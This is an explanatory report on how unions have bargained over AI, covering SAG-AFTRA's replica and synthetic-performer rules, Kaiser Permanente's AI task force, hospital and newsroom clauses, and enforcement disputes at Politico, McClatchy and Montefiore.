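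Studios don't need an actor's consent to alter a performance that stays substantially as the actor performed it or as the film was "scripted". That wording could have let a studio rewrite a scene after filming, change the actor's words by computer and call the result scripted. Under a second change, only a script that the actor received by the last day they performed the scene counts.

The union also won a minimum fee for independently created replicas. The 2023 terms required studios to get the actor's consent but let them negotiate any fee. Studios must now pay at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals wherever a human performance would have earned them.

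The largest reversal was on dubbing. The 2023 agreement let a studio use an actor's replica to produce a foreign-language version without the actor's consent. Studios will need consent for films and programmes that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027. Productions that start before then stay under the old rule indefinitely.

The 2026 agreement also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if that use requires the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio with a library of replicas could keep filming while its cast was on strike, making the strike much less costly for the studio. Studios can still make changes that never needed consent, such as cleaning up sound or adjusting the timing of a scene.

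Some of the other additions are weaker. A studio must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but it doesn't have to volunteer the reason. A studio that sells a replica stays responsible for how the buyer uses it unless the union approves the buyer, who must promise in writing to follow the same rules.

### The rule on synthetics

A synthetic is an AI-generated character that looks like a real performer but is not any identifiable one. Because there is no actor to ask for consent, the union bargains instead. Under the 2023 agreement, a producer who wanted to use a synthetic in place of a human performer had to notify SAG-AFTRA and negotiate over "appropriate consideration, if any". As with other duties to bargain, the producer could go ahead without a deal.

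Synthetics became a much bigger issue in 2025, when the AI-generated character Tilly Norwood attracted attention in Hollywood. One idea was a "Tilly tax", a levy on every use of a synthetic. The studios did not accept a levy in film and television, and the two sides agreed on a test instead.

Under the 2026 agreement, producers accept a principle "strongly favoring human performances". They say they "do not intend" to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. They also commit to a strict schedule for notice and bargaining. If a producer breaks any of these commitments, the union can go to arbitration.

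"Do not intend" is weaker than "will not". A producer could say it had no such intention when it signed but later changed its mind. But the agreement lets the union take violations to arbitration, and it is hard to see what would violate this sentence except using a synthetic that fails the test. An arbitrator would probably treat the sentence as a binding rule, though producers could use its wording to argue that it isn't one.

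The test is vague because the union and the studios did not define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The synthetic must add that value to the film, which suggests that saving the producer money is not enough. But a producer might argue that it would improve the film by spending the savings on better effects. If arbitrators accepted that argument, nearly any synthetic would pass, because nearly all of them are cheaper than an actor.

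The test is stricter because a producer may have to show that a synthetic performer adds significant value over a digital replica of a human performer, as well as over a performer on set. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction" between what synthetics and replicas can do. If he is right, most reasons for using a synthetic, such as having a character survive an explosion or work at 3 a.m., are also reasons for using a replica. The person replicated has to consent and can earn a fee.

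The 2026 agreement also lets the union seek damages for a breach that are "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned in the role. With that limit, a producer that broke the rule would owe roughly what it should have paid in the first place, and only if it lost the case.

#### A synthetic in a supporting role

Suppose a producer is making a thriller and wants a synthetic to play the hero's landlord. The part would take an actor five days at $2,000 a day, or $10,000. Generating the landlord would cost $2,000, so the producer would save $8,000. (All the figures are invented.)

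The producer first has to check whether the landlord is a synthetic under the agreement. The definition covers only characters that no natural person voices, so the landlord doesn't count if a human actor provides his voice. The rule also excludes non-human characters, so it wouldn't apply to a talking lizard. If the producer types a real actor's name into the AI system to give the landlord that actor's eyes, the 2023 terms require the actor's consent and a negotiated fee instead of talks with the union.

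If none of this applies, the producer must notify SAG-AFTRA and open talks. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, possibly including arbitration, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*. For a small part, the wait may deter a producer more than the fee, since a producer with a sound stage booked for next week could hire an actor by then.

In the talks, the union will want to know what the synthetic performer adds to the film. The producer says it is cheaper and always available, but the lower price benefits the producer rather than the film, and a digital replica of an actor would be just as available. The producer then says the landlord has to age 40 years during the story, but software can age a replica too.

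The producer would have a better argument if the landlord's face had to change slightly in every scene, so that the audience never quite recognised him. A replica might not work here, because it has to be recognisable as a particular actor. The union could answer that several actors, or one actor with digital effects, could do the job. The two sides would then be arguing about taste, and an arbitrator might well struggle to say who is right.

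The producer and the union could still settle. The producer might pay a fee, hire an actor for the voice or give up the idea. If the producer goes ahead without a deal, the union can take the dispute to arbitration. The Association of Talent Agents' summary mentions only damages as a remedy, and the 2023 agreement limited claims over synthetics to money. So the union could probably make the producer pay but not remove the landlord from the film.

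Whether the producer takes that risk depends on its chance of losing and the likely award. It saves $8,000 whether it wins or loses. If damages could not exceed the actor's $10,000, the producer would come out ahead on average as long as its chance of losing were below 80 percent. If an arbitrator might award $40,000, a 20 percent chance of losing would wipe out the saving. These figures exclude legal fees and delay, which make going ahead less attractive.

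A levy would have been simpler than the test, because nobody would have had to decide what the landlord added to the film. At $8,000 or more, it would have removed the producer's saving, but a producer with enough money could still have paid it and used as many synthetics as it liked. The test could block uses that no reasonable levy would, if arbitrators read it strictly. With a loose reading, the union may have got less than a modest levy would have given it.

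#### What the two sides and the members thought

Crabtree-Ireland said the rules would make sure synthetics "remain the exception" in the industry. In its statement on the vote, the AMPTP praised the agreement's "performer protections", wages and benefits, and called both unions' deals practical solutions. Ivy Kagen Bierman, a lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, told TheWrap that the required talks also give the union and the studios a chance to work out how they will use AI.

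Members approved the agreement with 91.42 percent of the vote, but only 19.25 percent of them returned a ballot, so about 18 percent of eligible members voted yes and fewer than 2 percent voted no. The result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms, because so few voted and because the package also included raises and a pension merger. Some actors consider anything short of a complete ban on synthetics a failure by their union, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*.

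Those actors are right that the agreement allows synthetic performers. A ban would have been clearer and would not have depended on an arbitrator's view of artistic value. But the studios would presumably have wanted a lot in return, and a ban would have bound only the producers who signed.

### Commercials, animation, games and other film work

SAG-AFTRA got firmer prices in advertising. Its 2025 commercials contract took effect without a strike (Johnston, Rothaus and colleagues, *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect*, 2025). According to SAG-AFTRA, an advertiser that uses a replica to generate a performance must get the performer's informed consent and pay 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual fees for holding and using the commercial. If the session fee is $1,000, the advertiser pays $1,500 before those other fees. Using a replica therefore can't save the advertiser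 money on the performer, though it may still save the cost of a studio and crew.

Advertisers also pay to use synthetic performers. *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract*, a guide for producers and advertisers, puts the price at 1.5 session fees, plus use fees where they apply, when a synthetic appears alongside at least one human principal performer. If all the performers are synthetic, the producer negotiates rates with the union. These payments are close to the levy that the union did not get in film and television. They may be easier to agree on in commercials because performers there already earn standard session and use fees that the parties can multiply.

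The commercials contract is also stricter about AI training. Advertisers need a performer's consent before they use the performer's data to train AI, whereas a film studio that licenses performances to an AI company only has to notify the union and talk with it. The same union negotiated both contracts, which suggests that the film clause is weaker because the studios wouldn't accept a stronger one, not because a stronger one was hard to write.

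Television animation producers must notify the union and bargain whenever they use a synthetic voice instead of a voice actor, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Summary of the Tentative 2023 Television Animation Agreement* (2024). They also need a performer's consent to generate a voice by typing that performer's name into an AI system. These terms resemble the 2023 live-action rules on synthetics as they stood before the union won the value test.

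Video game performers had to strike for their contract. By April 2025 they had been on strike for more than nine months, and the union's president at the time, Fran Drescher, blamed the employers for refusing fair terms on AI. Meanwhile the union signed interim agreements with AI protections covering more than 195 games, so some developers accepted such terms well before the large companies did. Members ratified a new agreement in July 2025. Technology Law's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* identifies the treatment of AI as the agreement's most notable change.

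Film crews have less to gain from rules on likeness because studios have little reason to copy their faces. Crew contracts instead deal with tools and tasks. The British Columbia crew agreement, for example, has rules on consultation and copyright liability. The Directors Guild of America began talks with the studios in May 2026, and TheWrap expected AI protections to be a key issue.

### What studios can and cannot do

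The table covers the writers' and actors' film and television agreements as they stand after the 2026 settlements. "Left free" means that the AI clauses in these agreements do not restrict the practice, though other clauses or copyright law might.

| What the studio wants to do | Treatment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Make a writer use ChatGPT to write | Banned | The writer may choose to use it if the studio agrees |
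| Use an actor's replica during a strike | Banned where the use needs consent | Applies if the actor could refuse to work |
| Give a writer an AI draft to rewrite | Priced | Full fee and credit, as if the draft did not exist; the studio must disclose it |
| Use an actor's replica in new scenes | Consent and a price | Pay for the days the actor would have worked, unless existing pay covers them |
| Use a replica of an actor not hired for the film | Consent and a price | At least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals where due |
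| Dub an actor into another language with a replica | Left free, then consent | Consent applies to productions that start filming from July 1, 2027 |
| Cast a synthetic in a human role | Notice, bargaining and a test | "Significant additional value"; damages may exceed a human's pay |
| License scripts or performances to an outside AI company | Notice and discussion | Only for paid licences to train commercial systems open to the public |
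| Train its own model on its own scripts | Left free | The guild reserves the right to challenge it in court |
| Film an AI-written script without hiring a writer | Left free, within limits | The studio may not do it to evade the rules on pay and credit |
| Generate a non-human character | Left free | Studios did this before generative AI |

Outsiders can see very little of how studios behave under these rules. According to the guild's magazine, Written By, the guild has met with each major studio about AI, as the 2023 agreement requires. But a studio can require that those meetings be confidential. As of November 2026, the guild was still asking members to get in touch if a studio had asked them to use AI or had given them AI-generated material. It was also telling them not to let studios use AI to transcribe pitch meetings, because a transcript would give the studio written material it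 had not paid for.

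## What do AI clauses outside entertainment constrain?

Most AI clauses that unions have won outside film and television govern how employers introduce a system and what they owe people who lose work, but few let a union stop the system. Hospitals, hotels, game studios and universities have agreed to give notice, hold talks, pay severance or avoid certain layoffs. Small differences in wording can decide whether a worker gets any of these protections.

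### How common the clauses are

Nobody has a full count of AI clauses in American contracts, partly because private employers and unions generally don't have to publish them. For *Negotiating Tech*, Kresge (2025) reviewed more than 500 agreements and collected provisions on workplace technology from over 175 of them. That share, about a third, doesn't measure how common AI restrictions are, because the inventory covers all kinds of digital technology and includes long-standing provisions, and Kresge compiled it to show the range of what unions have tried. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, has AI language in some 85 to 90 contracts, but its members write for a living and had reason to act sooner than most.

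The Equitable Growth survey of union members in early 2025 comes closer to a national figure. It asked members whether, as far as they knew, their contract required their employer to do any of six things, such as give notice of new tracking tools, limit the data the tools collect, or let workers dispute decisions based on the data. Thirty-eight percent reported at least one requirement, and 42 percent didn't know. Notice was the most common, at 23 percent, and the right to correct data was among the least common, at 12 percent. Few members reported three or more.

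Because so many members were unsure, the true share could be well above 38 percent. Among members who gave a definite answer, about two-thirds reported a clause. If everyone who was unsure also had one, the share would be 80 percent. Both calculations assume that the definite answers were correct.

One result gives some reason to doubt members' reports. Fifty-one percent of members whose union last negotiated in 2021 or earlier reported a clause, compared with 36 percent of those with contracts from 2024 or 2025. If concern about AI had produced most of these clauses, they should be more common in newer contracts. Older contracts may contain terms on cameras and vehicle tracking, or members may misremember. Hertel-Fernandez doubts that the gap arose because members had longer to learn what was in the older contracts, since some kinds of clause were not more common in them.

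The questions also concerned tools that monitor and manage workers, so the answers don't show how many contracts deal with AI that does the work itself. The survey came before most of the agreements described below.

Having a clause also does not guarantee influence. Asked whether they had meaningful input into how their employer used technology in their job, 38 percent of members agreed and 34 percent disagreed, and the most common single answer was "strongly disagree". Members who reported a clause were more likely to feel they had input, though members who follow union business closely may be more likely to report both.

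### Kaiser Permanente's task force

The most ambitious American attempt to give workers input is at Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit that insures 12.9 million members and runs the hospitals and clinics that treat them. The Alliance of Health Care Unions represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees, including nurses, technicians and service staff. For *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) watched the two sides negotiate over AI in 2025.

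Kaiser and its unions, which have had a formal partnership since 1997, assigned the topic of AI to a separate subgroup with 17 representatives from each side. The subgroup met six times between May and August, for two or three days each time and more than 150 hours in total. Its members used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains why it wants something before anyone proposes terms.

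Kaiser and the unions disagreed most over when workers should become involved. Both favoured "early involvement", but the unions wanted it to begin when Kaiser first defined the problem it hoped to solve. Some managers thought the earliest realistic point was when rollout planning began.

Consider a hypothetical case in which patients wait too long on the phone and Kaiser is considering an AI system to answer calls. Workers who joined at the first stage could argue that patients keep calling back because there are too few appointments, and Kaiser might never buy the system. Workers who joined at the rollout could discuss only training and timing.

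Managers objected that Kaiser's regions buy much of their own technology, that vendors' terms are often confidential, and that the company wanted to move fast. The unions replied that leaving workers out itself caused delay, because Kaiser had bought tools that didn't suit the work. One manager also warned that a promise to involve workers at "inception" would lead to repeated grievances, since pilots begin in many places and nobody could say when a project had started. This is a fair objection to the word, but a clause could have named an event instead, such as signing a vendor contract.

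The unions asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already used, and managers said compiling one might not be feasible. The managers also resisted giving union representatives seats on existing technology committees. Kochan and colleagues noticed that few of the managers in the room chose or bought technology.

#### What the agreement requires

In *AI and Technology* (2025), which they agreed to on August 22, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions created a new task force with five members from each side. It can discuss planned systems, identify training needs and "make recommendations", but it cannot approve or reject a system. It covers projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets, so a tool that one region buys for itself is not covered unless the task force agrees to take it up.

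The agreement also gives new work to Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams, in which frontline workers and managers from one department meet to improve how they do their jobs. The teams are to receive training in innovation and record their ideas for using technology in a shared database. This could give workers real influence over which tools Kaiser builds, but a team has no right to refuse a tool that someone else has chosen. The two sides did not decide which body would pass the teams' ideas to the task force.

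A preamble adds that AI should support staff's judgment, and that people should be able to check its output and step in "as appropriate". This wording came out of an argument about who could override an AI recommendation. Managers pointed out that the law already makes licensed clinicians responsible for their decisions. The unions also represent many people without licences and wanted those workers' judgment protected too, so the preamble mentions "professional practice" as well as clinical judgment. Kochan and colleagues conclude that the preamble sets no clear, enforceable limits.

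Kaiser's firmest new duty is to inform the union, "per local practice", of any new AI technology for tracking productivity or performance. A union that thinks Kaiser has failed to do so must use the dispute procedure in its local contract.

None of this protects jobs directly, because an older agreement already did. In the partnership's early years, Kaiser accepted an employment and income security agreement that protects workers against layoffs during restructuring or technological change. It is still in force, which helps explain why the subgroup spent little time on job losses. A union that copied Kaiser's AI terms without the older agreement would have much less protection than the Alliance has.

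#### What survived the strikes

The AI terms were ready in August 2025, but pay talks went badly. Alliance unions struck for five days in October, and one of them struck again for about a month in early 2026. In January, Kaiser moved the unresolved national issues to talks with each local union, according to *Alliance union agreements ratified*, a message to employees (Holmes and Peasnall, 2026). By mid-April, members had ratified 52 local contracts with the 21.5 percent raise that Kaiser had offered in October.

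The AI terms survived, but accounts differ on where they are now. Kochan and colleagues describe them as an addendum to each local contract. OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in the Alliance, told its members that the terms are in a separate Partnership Addendum between Kaiser and all the Alliance unions. Pay, benefits and protections against subcontracting moved into the local contracts, where the union can enforce them through its own grievance procedure.

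The location could matter when the contracts expire. According to OFNHP, the split exists because the Partnership Addendum holds the "permissive" subjects, which under US law an employer may refuse to negotiate and a union cannot lawfully strike to insist on. OFNHP's contracts run until June 2029, and Kaiser might then decline to renew the task force. But a duty to disclose monitoring tools is probably a mandatory subject, whatever the two sides call it.

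Kaiser and the Alliance had 120 days after ratification, until about August 2026, to set up the task force. The agreement required regional councils to assign responsibility for the teams' new work by April 1, two weeks before Kaiser announced that members had ratified the contracts.

Kochan was not a neutral observer at the outset, because he had already presented his own framework for involving workers in AI to both sides. The agreement partly follows that framework. The researchers sat in on the unions' private meetings but not on management's, and both sides could comment on a draft. Their praise for the process therefore deserves some caution, but their finding that the preamble lacks enforceable limits is more persuasive because they were sympathetic observers.

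### What other employers have promised

The strength of the notice and bargaining clause at ZeniMax, the Microsoft-owned game company, depends on what management must negotiate over. The first AI agreement there, which the Communications Workers of America announced in 2023, promised bargaining over AI's impact on members, known as effects bargaining. If a studio wanted AI to test its games for bugs, the testers could negotiate over training, workloads or severance, but the studio could refuse to discuss whether to use the tool.

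The Culinary Union, the local branch of UNITE HERE, won more definite terms for Las Vegas hotel workers in 2023. Its contracts with the large casino operators require advance notice of technology that would affect jobs, training for any new jobs the technology creates, and severance of $2,000 per year of service for workers it displaces. A casino that displaced 50 workers who averaged eight years of service would owe $800,000. That might stop it from buying machines that save little, but it would hardly matter if the machines saved $2 million a year.

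UNITE HERE has a different arrangement with Aramark, which runs the catering at many American stadiums and convention centres. Kochan and colleagues describe it as a company-wide framework that guides local talks over new technology. A shared framework suits a company whose sites differ a lot, and it gives each local union a starting point.

Nurses have focused on clinical judgment and staffing. At 17 hospitals owned by HCA Healthcare, a large for-profit chain, they ratified contracts that National Nurses United said would ensure they "have a say in the implementation of new technology", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA*. This is much like what managers at Kaiser were willing to offer, because the nurses' say begins after the hospital has chosen the system.

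More than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian won their first AI safeguards in February 2026, at the end of New York City's largest nursing strike in decades (Fortune, 2026). Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh won theirs without striking, though 99 percent of those voting had authorised a strike eleven days before they ratified the contract on October 26. The union describes the hospital's first AI agreement as one "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment" (Goldstein, 2026). The contract also raises staffing levels across the hospital's units.

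Pairing AI limits with staffing levels makes sense because a hospital could argue that software has lightened nurses' work enough for each to take another patient. If the AI agreement rules out that argument, it protects staffing levels as well as restricting the software.

Pennsylvania's state government agreed with the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) to run a pilot of how state employees might use AI, followed by an evaluation. A pilot constrains the employer very little, but it could give the union evidence about workloads and errors before the two sides negotiate permanent terms.

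The boldest demand came from the union at Hyundai Motor in South Korea, which declared in January 2026 that no humanoid robot would enter its plants without an agreement between labour and management. The declaration is not a contract clause, though the union could make it expensive to ignore by shutting down the assembly lines. But Hyundai planned to use its robots first in the US state of Georgia, where the Korean union represents no workers. Even a veto over every Korean plant would not stop the company from building more of its cars in Georgia.

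### Four ways around a clause

An employer can reduce its need for workers without doing the exact thing a clause forbids. It can leave posts unfilled, freeze hiring, send the work to another company, or lay people off and give a different reason. The table shows how well several clauses would probably work in these cases. It counts hiring freezes as unfilled posts because the clauses treat the two alike.

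| Promise | Posts left unfilled | Work sent to a vendor that uses AI | Layoffs with another stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Illinois University: no layoffs as "a direct result" of generative AI | No protection | Doubtful | Union must show that AI was the direct cause |
| Las Vegas hotels: severance for people displaced by technology | No protection | Doubtful | Union must show that technology was the cause |
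| Montefiore hospital: a meeting if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing | Possible protection | In dispute | Union must show that AI was a cause |
| Kaiser: older protection against layoffs in restructuring or technological change | No protection | Depends partly on separate subcontracting terms | Protection if the cause is restructuring |
| Allegheny General: higher staffing levels | Protection if too few nurses remain | Protection if too few nurses remain | Protection if too few nurses remain |

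#### Vacancies and hiring freezes

Ordinary turnover can shrink a workforce quickly. Suppose the insurer from the earlier sections loses a tenth of its claims handlers each year. If it starts with 400 and replaces nobody, it will have 360 after one year, 324 after two and about 292 after three. Over a typical contract, it could lose more than 100 jobs without laying anyone off.

Neither a ban on layoffs nor severance helps here. Applicants lose out, and they can't file a grievance because they don't belong to the bargaining unit. The remaining handlers also lose out if their workload rises. A union could ask the insurer to fill vacancies or to cap the number of claims per handler. Both demands are harder to win than a ban on AI layoffs, because they cost the employer money even if it never buys an AI system.

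#### Layoffs with another stated cause

Most job cuts have several causes. Suppose a university buys a chatbot that answers students' questions about their courses. Enrolment falls the next year, and the university lays off four of its twelve advisers. It might have kept all twelve if enrolment had held steady, but it needed the chatbot to manage with eight. If the contract bans layoffs that are a "direct result" of AI, as the one at Eastern Illinois does, the university can point to the enrolment figures and will probably win a dispute over the layoffs.

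The union would do better with a ban on layoffs to which AI "contributes". It would do better still if the contract presumed that a new system caused any layoff within a year of its introduction, unless the employer could show otherwise. The university has the budget papers and the vendor's sales pitch, so it can more easily prove the cause. But it would resist such a rule, because the rule could also block cuts it would have made anyway.

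Kaiser's older agreement avoids much of this argument because it covers restructuring as well as technology. A clause limited to AI encourages it, because the employer has a reason to describe its plans as something other than AI.

#### Work sent to a vendor

Nurses at Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx ratified their contract on February 14, 2026, after a strike (AJMC, 2026). Under its AI clause, "if artificial intelligence technology causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines nurses' ability to care for patients, the hospital is supposed to meet with the union to avoid those effects.

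Soon after the strike, the hospital told 12 registered nurses that the way they worked would change. The nurses did utilisation review, checking that treatment records met insurers' requirements for payment. In a letter dated May 28, the hospital eliminated their jobs, effective July 12. The work went to a contractor called Datavant.

The New York State Nurses Association filed a grievance because the hospital had sent the layoff notice without meeting first. In *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, Hughes (2026) reports that Montefiore's executives say they do not know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the clause may not apply. Shaiju Kalathil, a nurse on the union's executive board, replied that Datavant "heavily uses A.I." for such work.

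If an arbitrator accepted the hospital's argument, an employer could avoid the clause by not asking its vendors what they use. A contract can prevent this by requiring the employer to find out and tell the union, or by applying the clause to any automated system, whoever runs it. Kaiser's doubts about listing its own AI tools suggest the first option is harder than it sounds, even for an employer acting in good faith.

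Hospitals also get AI through software they already use. Epic, whose electronic records cover 325 million patients, has put AI into the background of its programs, according to Healthcare Brew. A clause that applies when the hospital "introduces" a new system might not cover AI added in a routine update.

The union at Montefiore would also have to show that AI caused the loss of staff. The hospital could answer that the jobs were lost because it hired a contractor, Datavant, which might have used 12 people in another state rather than AI. The cause would not matter if there were a general ban on contracting out. Without one, the union has to argue that the hospital chose Datavant because AI made its service cheaper. That would be very hard to prove without knowing how Datavant does the work.

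A second AI clause bars the hospital from requiring AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. But a Montefiore spokesperson described the tool as a "nonclinical program" for handling paperwork, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026). Utilisation review is paperwork, but it can also require a nurse to judge what treatment a patient needed. Marilyn Shuler, one of the 12 and a nurse there for 39 years, asked the hospital to keep a licensed nurse on the final review. A clause requiring this would apply to a contractor's staff as well as its software.

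Older parts of the contract may be more useful. The displacement rules let the nurses use their seniority to claim other jobs in the hospital, though some are retiring instead. In the second grievance, the nurses suspect managers are now doing some of the work Datavant was supposed to take over. If they are right, the hospital has given managers work that the contract reserves for union members, and the union can pursue that complaint without proving anything about AI.

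## What happens when an employer breaks an AI clause?

A union that thinks an employer has broken an AI clause normally files a grievance, a formal complaint that can end in arbitration. The clearest test so far is the dispute between Politico and the PEN Guild, the union for journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News. The guild won, but it took 21 months from its first grievance to get rid of both AI tools it had complained about.

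### Politico's two tools

PEN Guild members ratified their first contract in 2024. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes two main requirements in the contract's AI article. Politico must give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces an AI tool that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. Reiber's *AI in Court* (2025) reports that the contract also provides extra severance for AI-related layoffs.

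In August 2024 Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic National Convention near the top of its homepage, without an editor checking them. The guild filed a grievance that month. Politico used the feature again for the vice-presidential debate in October.

The second tool, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with Capitol AI to write 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, citing articles by Politico's journalists. Its errors included a claim that *Roe v. Wade* was still law, according to The NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025).

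Politico argued that neither tool fell under the journalists' contract. According to Reiber, it first called the summaries "just transcripts" and said they didn't affect anyone's job because reporters don't transcribe things. This argument concerned the notice clause, which applies only to tools that affect job duties or could lead to layoffs.

Politico's deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, testified that he would not publish some of Report Builder's output as articles. But he said the newsroom's standards didn't apply to the tool, because product and engineering teams had built it "outside the newsroom" and editorial staff didn't review what it wrote, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards*. If the arbitrator had accepted this defence, Politico could have avoided its duty to have people check AI output by leaving them out of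 the process.

The arbitrator ruled for the guild on November 26, 2025. He found that Politico had given no proper notice or chance to bargain over either tool, and had launched both without human oversight. He also wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output" if accuracy is the baseline. Neither breach depended on the tools' errors, so even a tool that made no mistakes would have needed notice and a human check.

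| Date | Event | Months since first grievance (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Politico uses Live Summaries; the guild files a grievance | 0 |
| October 2024 | Politico uses Live Summaries again | 1 |
| March 2025 | Report Builder goes live | 7 |
| July 2025 | Arbitration hearing | 11 |
| November 2025 | Ruling | 15 |
| May 2026 | Politico agrees to shut down Report Builder and not to revive Live Summaries | 21 |

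Subscribers could use Report Builder for up to 14 months, about eight before the ruling and six after it. Under the contract, Politico should have waited 60 days and negotiated.

The arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract, but the shutdown came from the talks that followed. The NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* describes months of meetings in which the guild and management negotiated a remedy. The shutdown went further than the contract, whose two clauses would have let Politico launch the same tools again after giving notice, bargaining and adding an editor. The ruling probably gave the guild the leverage to get more. It may also have helped that Politico had little reason to fight for a product whose output its own deputy editor wouldn't publish.

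The union calls the ruling a precedent for the whole American news industry. Other arbitrators may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and they will be interpreting contracts with different wording. Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief told staff that they respected the decision but that "we must adapt quickly" (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*).

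### McClatchy's rewriting tool

McClatchy, which owns about 30 American newspapers, introduced a "content scaling agent" in early 2026. The tool runs on Anthropic's Claude and turns a published article into a summary, a video script or a version for a particular audience. In one example from TheWrap's "More Stories, More Inventory", the tool cut a nearly 1,100-word story about a supermarket's customer scales to 212 words, mostly bullet points.

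Many unions at McClatchy papers have contracts that require notice of new technology, normally 30 days, according to *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In April, unions at the *Miami Herald*, the *Sacramento Bee* and the *Kansas City Star* filed grievances alleging that the company had made a "major technological change" without warning. Unions in Idaho and Washington State filed their own. Six months later, Mills Rodrigo reported no ruling on any of them.

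The journalists learned about McClatchy's AI experiments largely by accident. In Tacoma, staff noticed that a colleague's story had reappeared on the paper's website with whole paragraphs rewritten. A union official said in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) that this was a test nobody had told them about. The *Sacramento Bee* newsroom heard of the scaling agent only because an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary.

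These reporters could see the tool's output on their own website, but claims handlers at an insurer would find it much harder to notice a system that scored claims before they reached anyone's desk. A notice clause relies on the employer to report what it is doing, and a union can't file a grievance over a system it doesn't know exists. Public disclosure would also help unions, but McClatchy has cut back on it. In April it changed the tool so that one type of article carried an AI disclaimer only if a journalist added it, and it removed its AI guidelines from the *Miami Herald*'s website.

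One right that did work quickly was the *Bee* reporters' right to withhold their bylines. They used it in March, before any arbitrator was involved, and by April the AI versions of their stories carried an editor's name and a disclosure instead. The reporters didn't have to prove a breach, because they could use the right themselves. Withholding bylines did not end the use of the tool, though. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, told staff that the company owned their work and would use it whether or not they took credit. Some reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* also worried that refusing would reduce their page views, which their managers track.

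Journalists in Washington State had the option of striking because they were still negotiating a contract. *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* (West, 2026) reports that they held a one-day strike in May over alleged unfair labour practices. In July they and their colleagues in Idaho ratified an agreement that bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, and from disciplining people for a chatbot's mistakes.

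#### The September layoffs

On September 10, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised workers, about 40 percent of those the NewsGuild represents at the company, according to The NewsGuild's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). Whether the layoffs broke any AI clause may depend on the wording of each newspaper's contract.

The Sacramento contract says that introducing AI cannot directly lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, a reporter and union officer there, said in Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* that "directly" leaves a lot of wiggle room. The union would have the same trouble proving the cause as the union at Eastern Illinois University. When the Idaho union formally asked for information, McClatchy answered that being unable to afford the wages was not the reason for its job cuts, which rules out one explanation without supporting another.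 McClatchy may have chosen that answer carefully, because American employers that say in bargaining that they can't afford to pay may have to show the union their financial records.

The Idaho contract may be easier to enforce. Bryan Clark, a columnist whom the *Statesman* laid off, said the contract forbids the company from replacing union work with AI and that the union would go to arbitration if the company tried. This wording covers what happens to the work after the layoffs, not the motive for them, so the union can compare what the ten laid-off members used to write with what the paper publishes now.

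Even so, the clause wouldn't help if the paper stopped covering something. In Tacoma, McClatchy cut the reporter who covered city hall and local schools. If nobody covers city hall any more, AI has not replaced that reporter's work, even if the company is spending the savings on AI.

### Disputes outside a contract

In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a charge against Llama Productions over the online game *Fortnite*, in which Darth Vader answered players in an AI version of the late James Earl Jones's voice. Jones's family had agreed to this, but the union objected to the lack of notice and bargaining. It took the complaint to the National Labor Relations Board as a breach of labour law, not to an arbitrator as a breach of contract. The charge has produced no ruling on whether the company had to bargain.

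A clause is useful even when enforcement is slow. PEN Guild could point to a 60-day rule that Politico had agreed to, while SAG-AFTRA could rely only on the general legal duty to bargain.

### Evidence and remedies

An employer may not know enough about a vendor's system to answer a union's questions, as with Montefiore's contractor. American law generally requires employers to give unions relevant information, but this helps little if the vendor hasn't shared that information with the employer.

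The model contract language from AFT, the teachers' union, includes a right to audit generative AI systems. This right binds only the employer, so the employer would have to secure the same access from the vendor when it buys the system. If the union waits for a dispute before asking for access, it will often be too late to get it.

The remedy can also be too small. An arbitrator can order an employer to reinstate people it wrongly laid off and pay their lost wages. But if the employer only failed to give notice, workers may not have lost any pay, so the arbitrator has no obvious sum to award.

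Suppose a publisher's new AI product would earn $50,000 a month, and its contract requires 60 days' notice before launch (the figures are invented). Waiting would cost the publisher about $100,000 in earnings. If it launches immediately and has to shut the product down 14 months later, it will have earned $700,000. It might owe nothing except its legal fees, in which case it would do better by breaking the clause.

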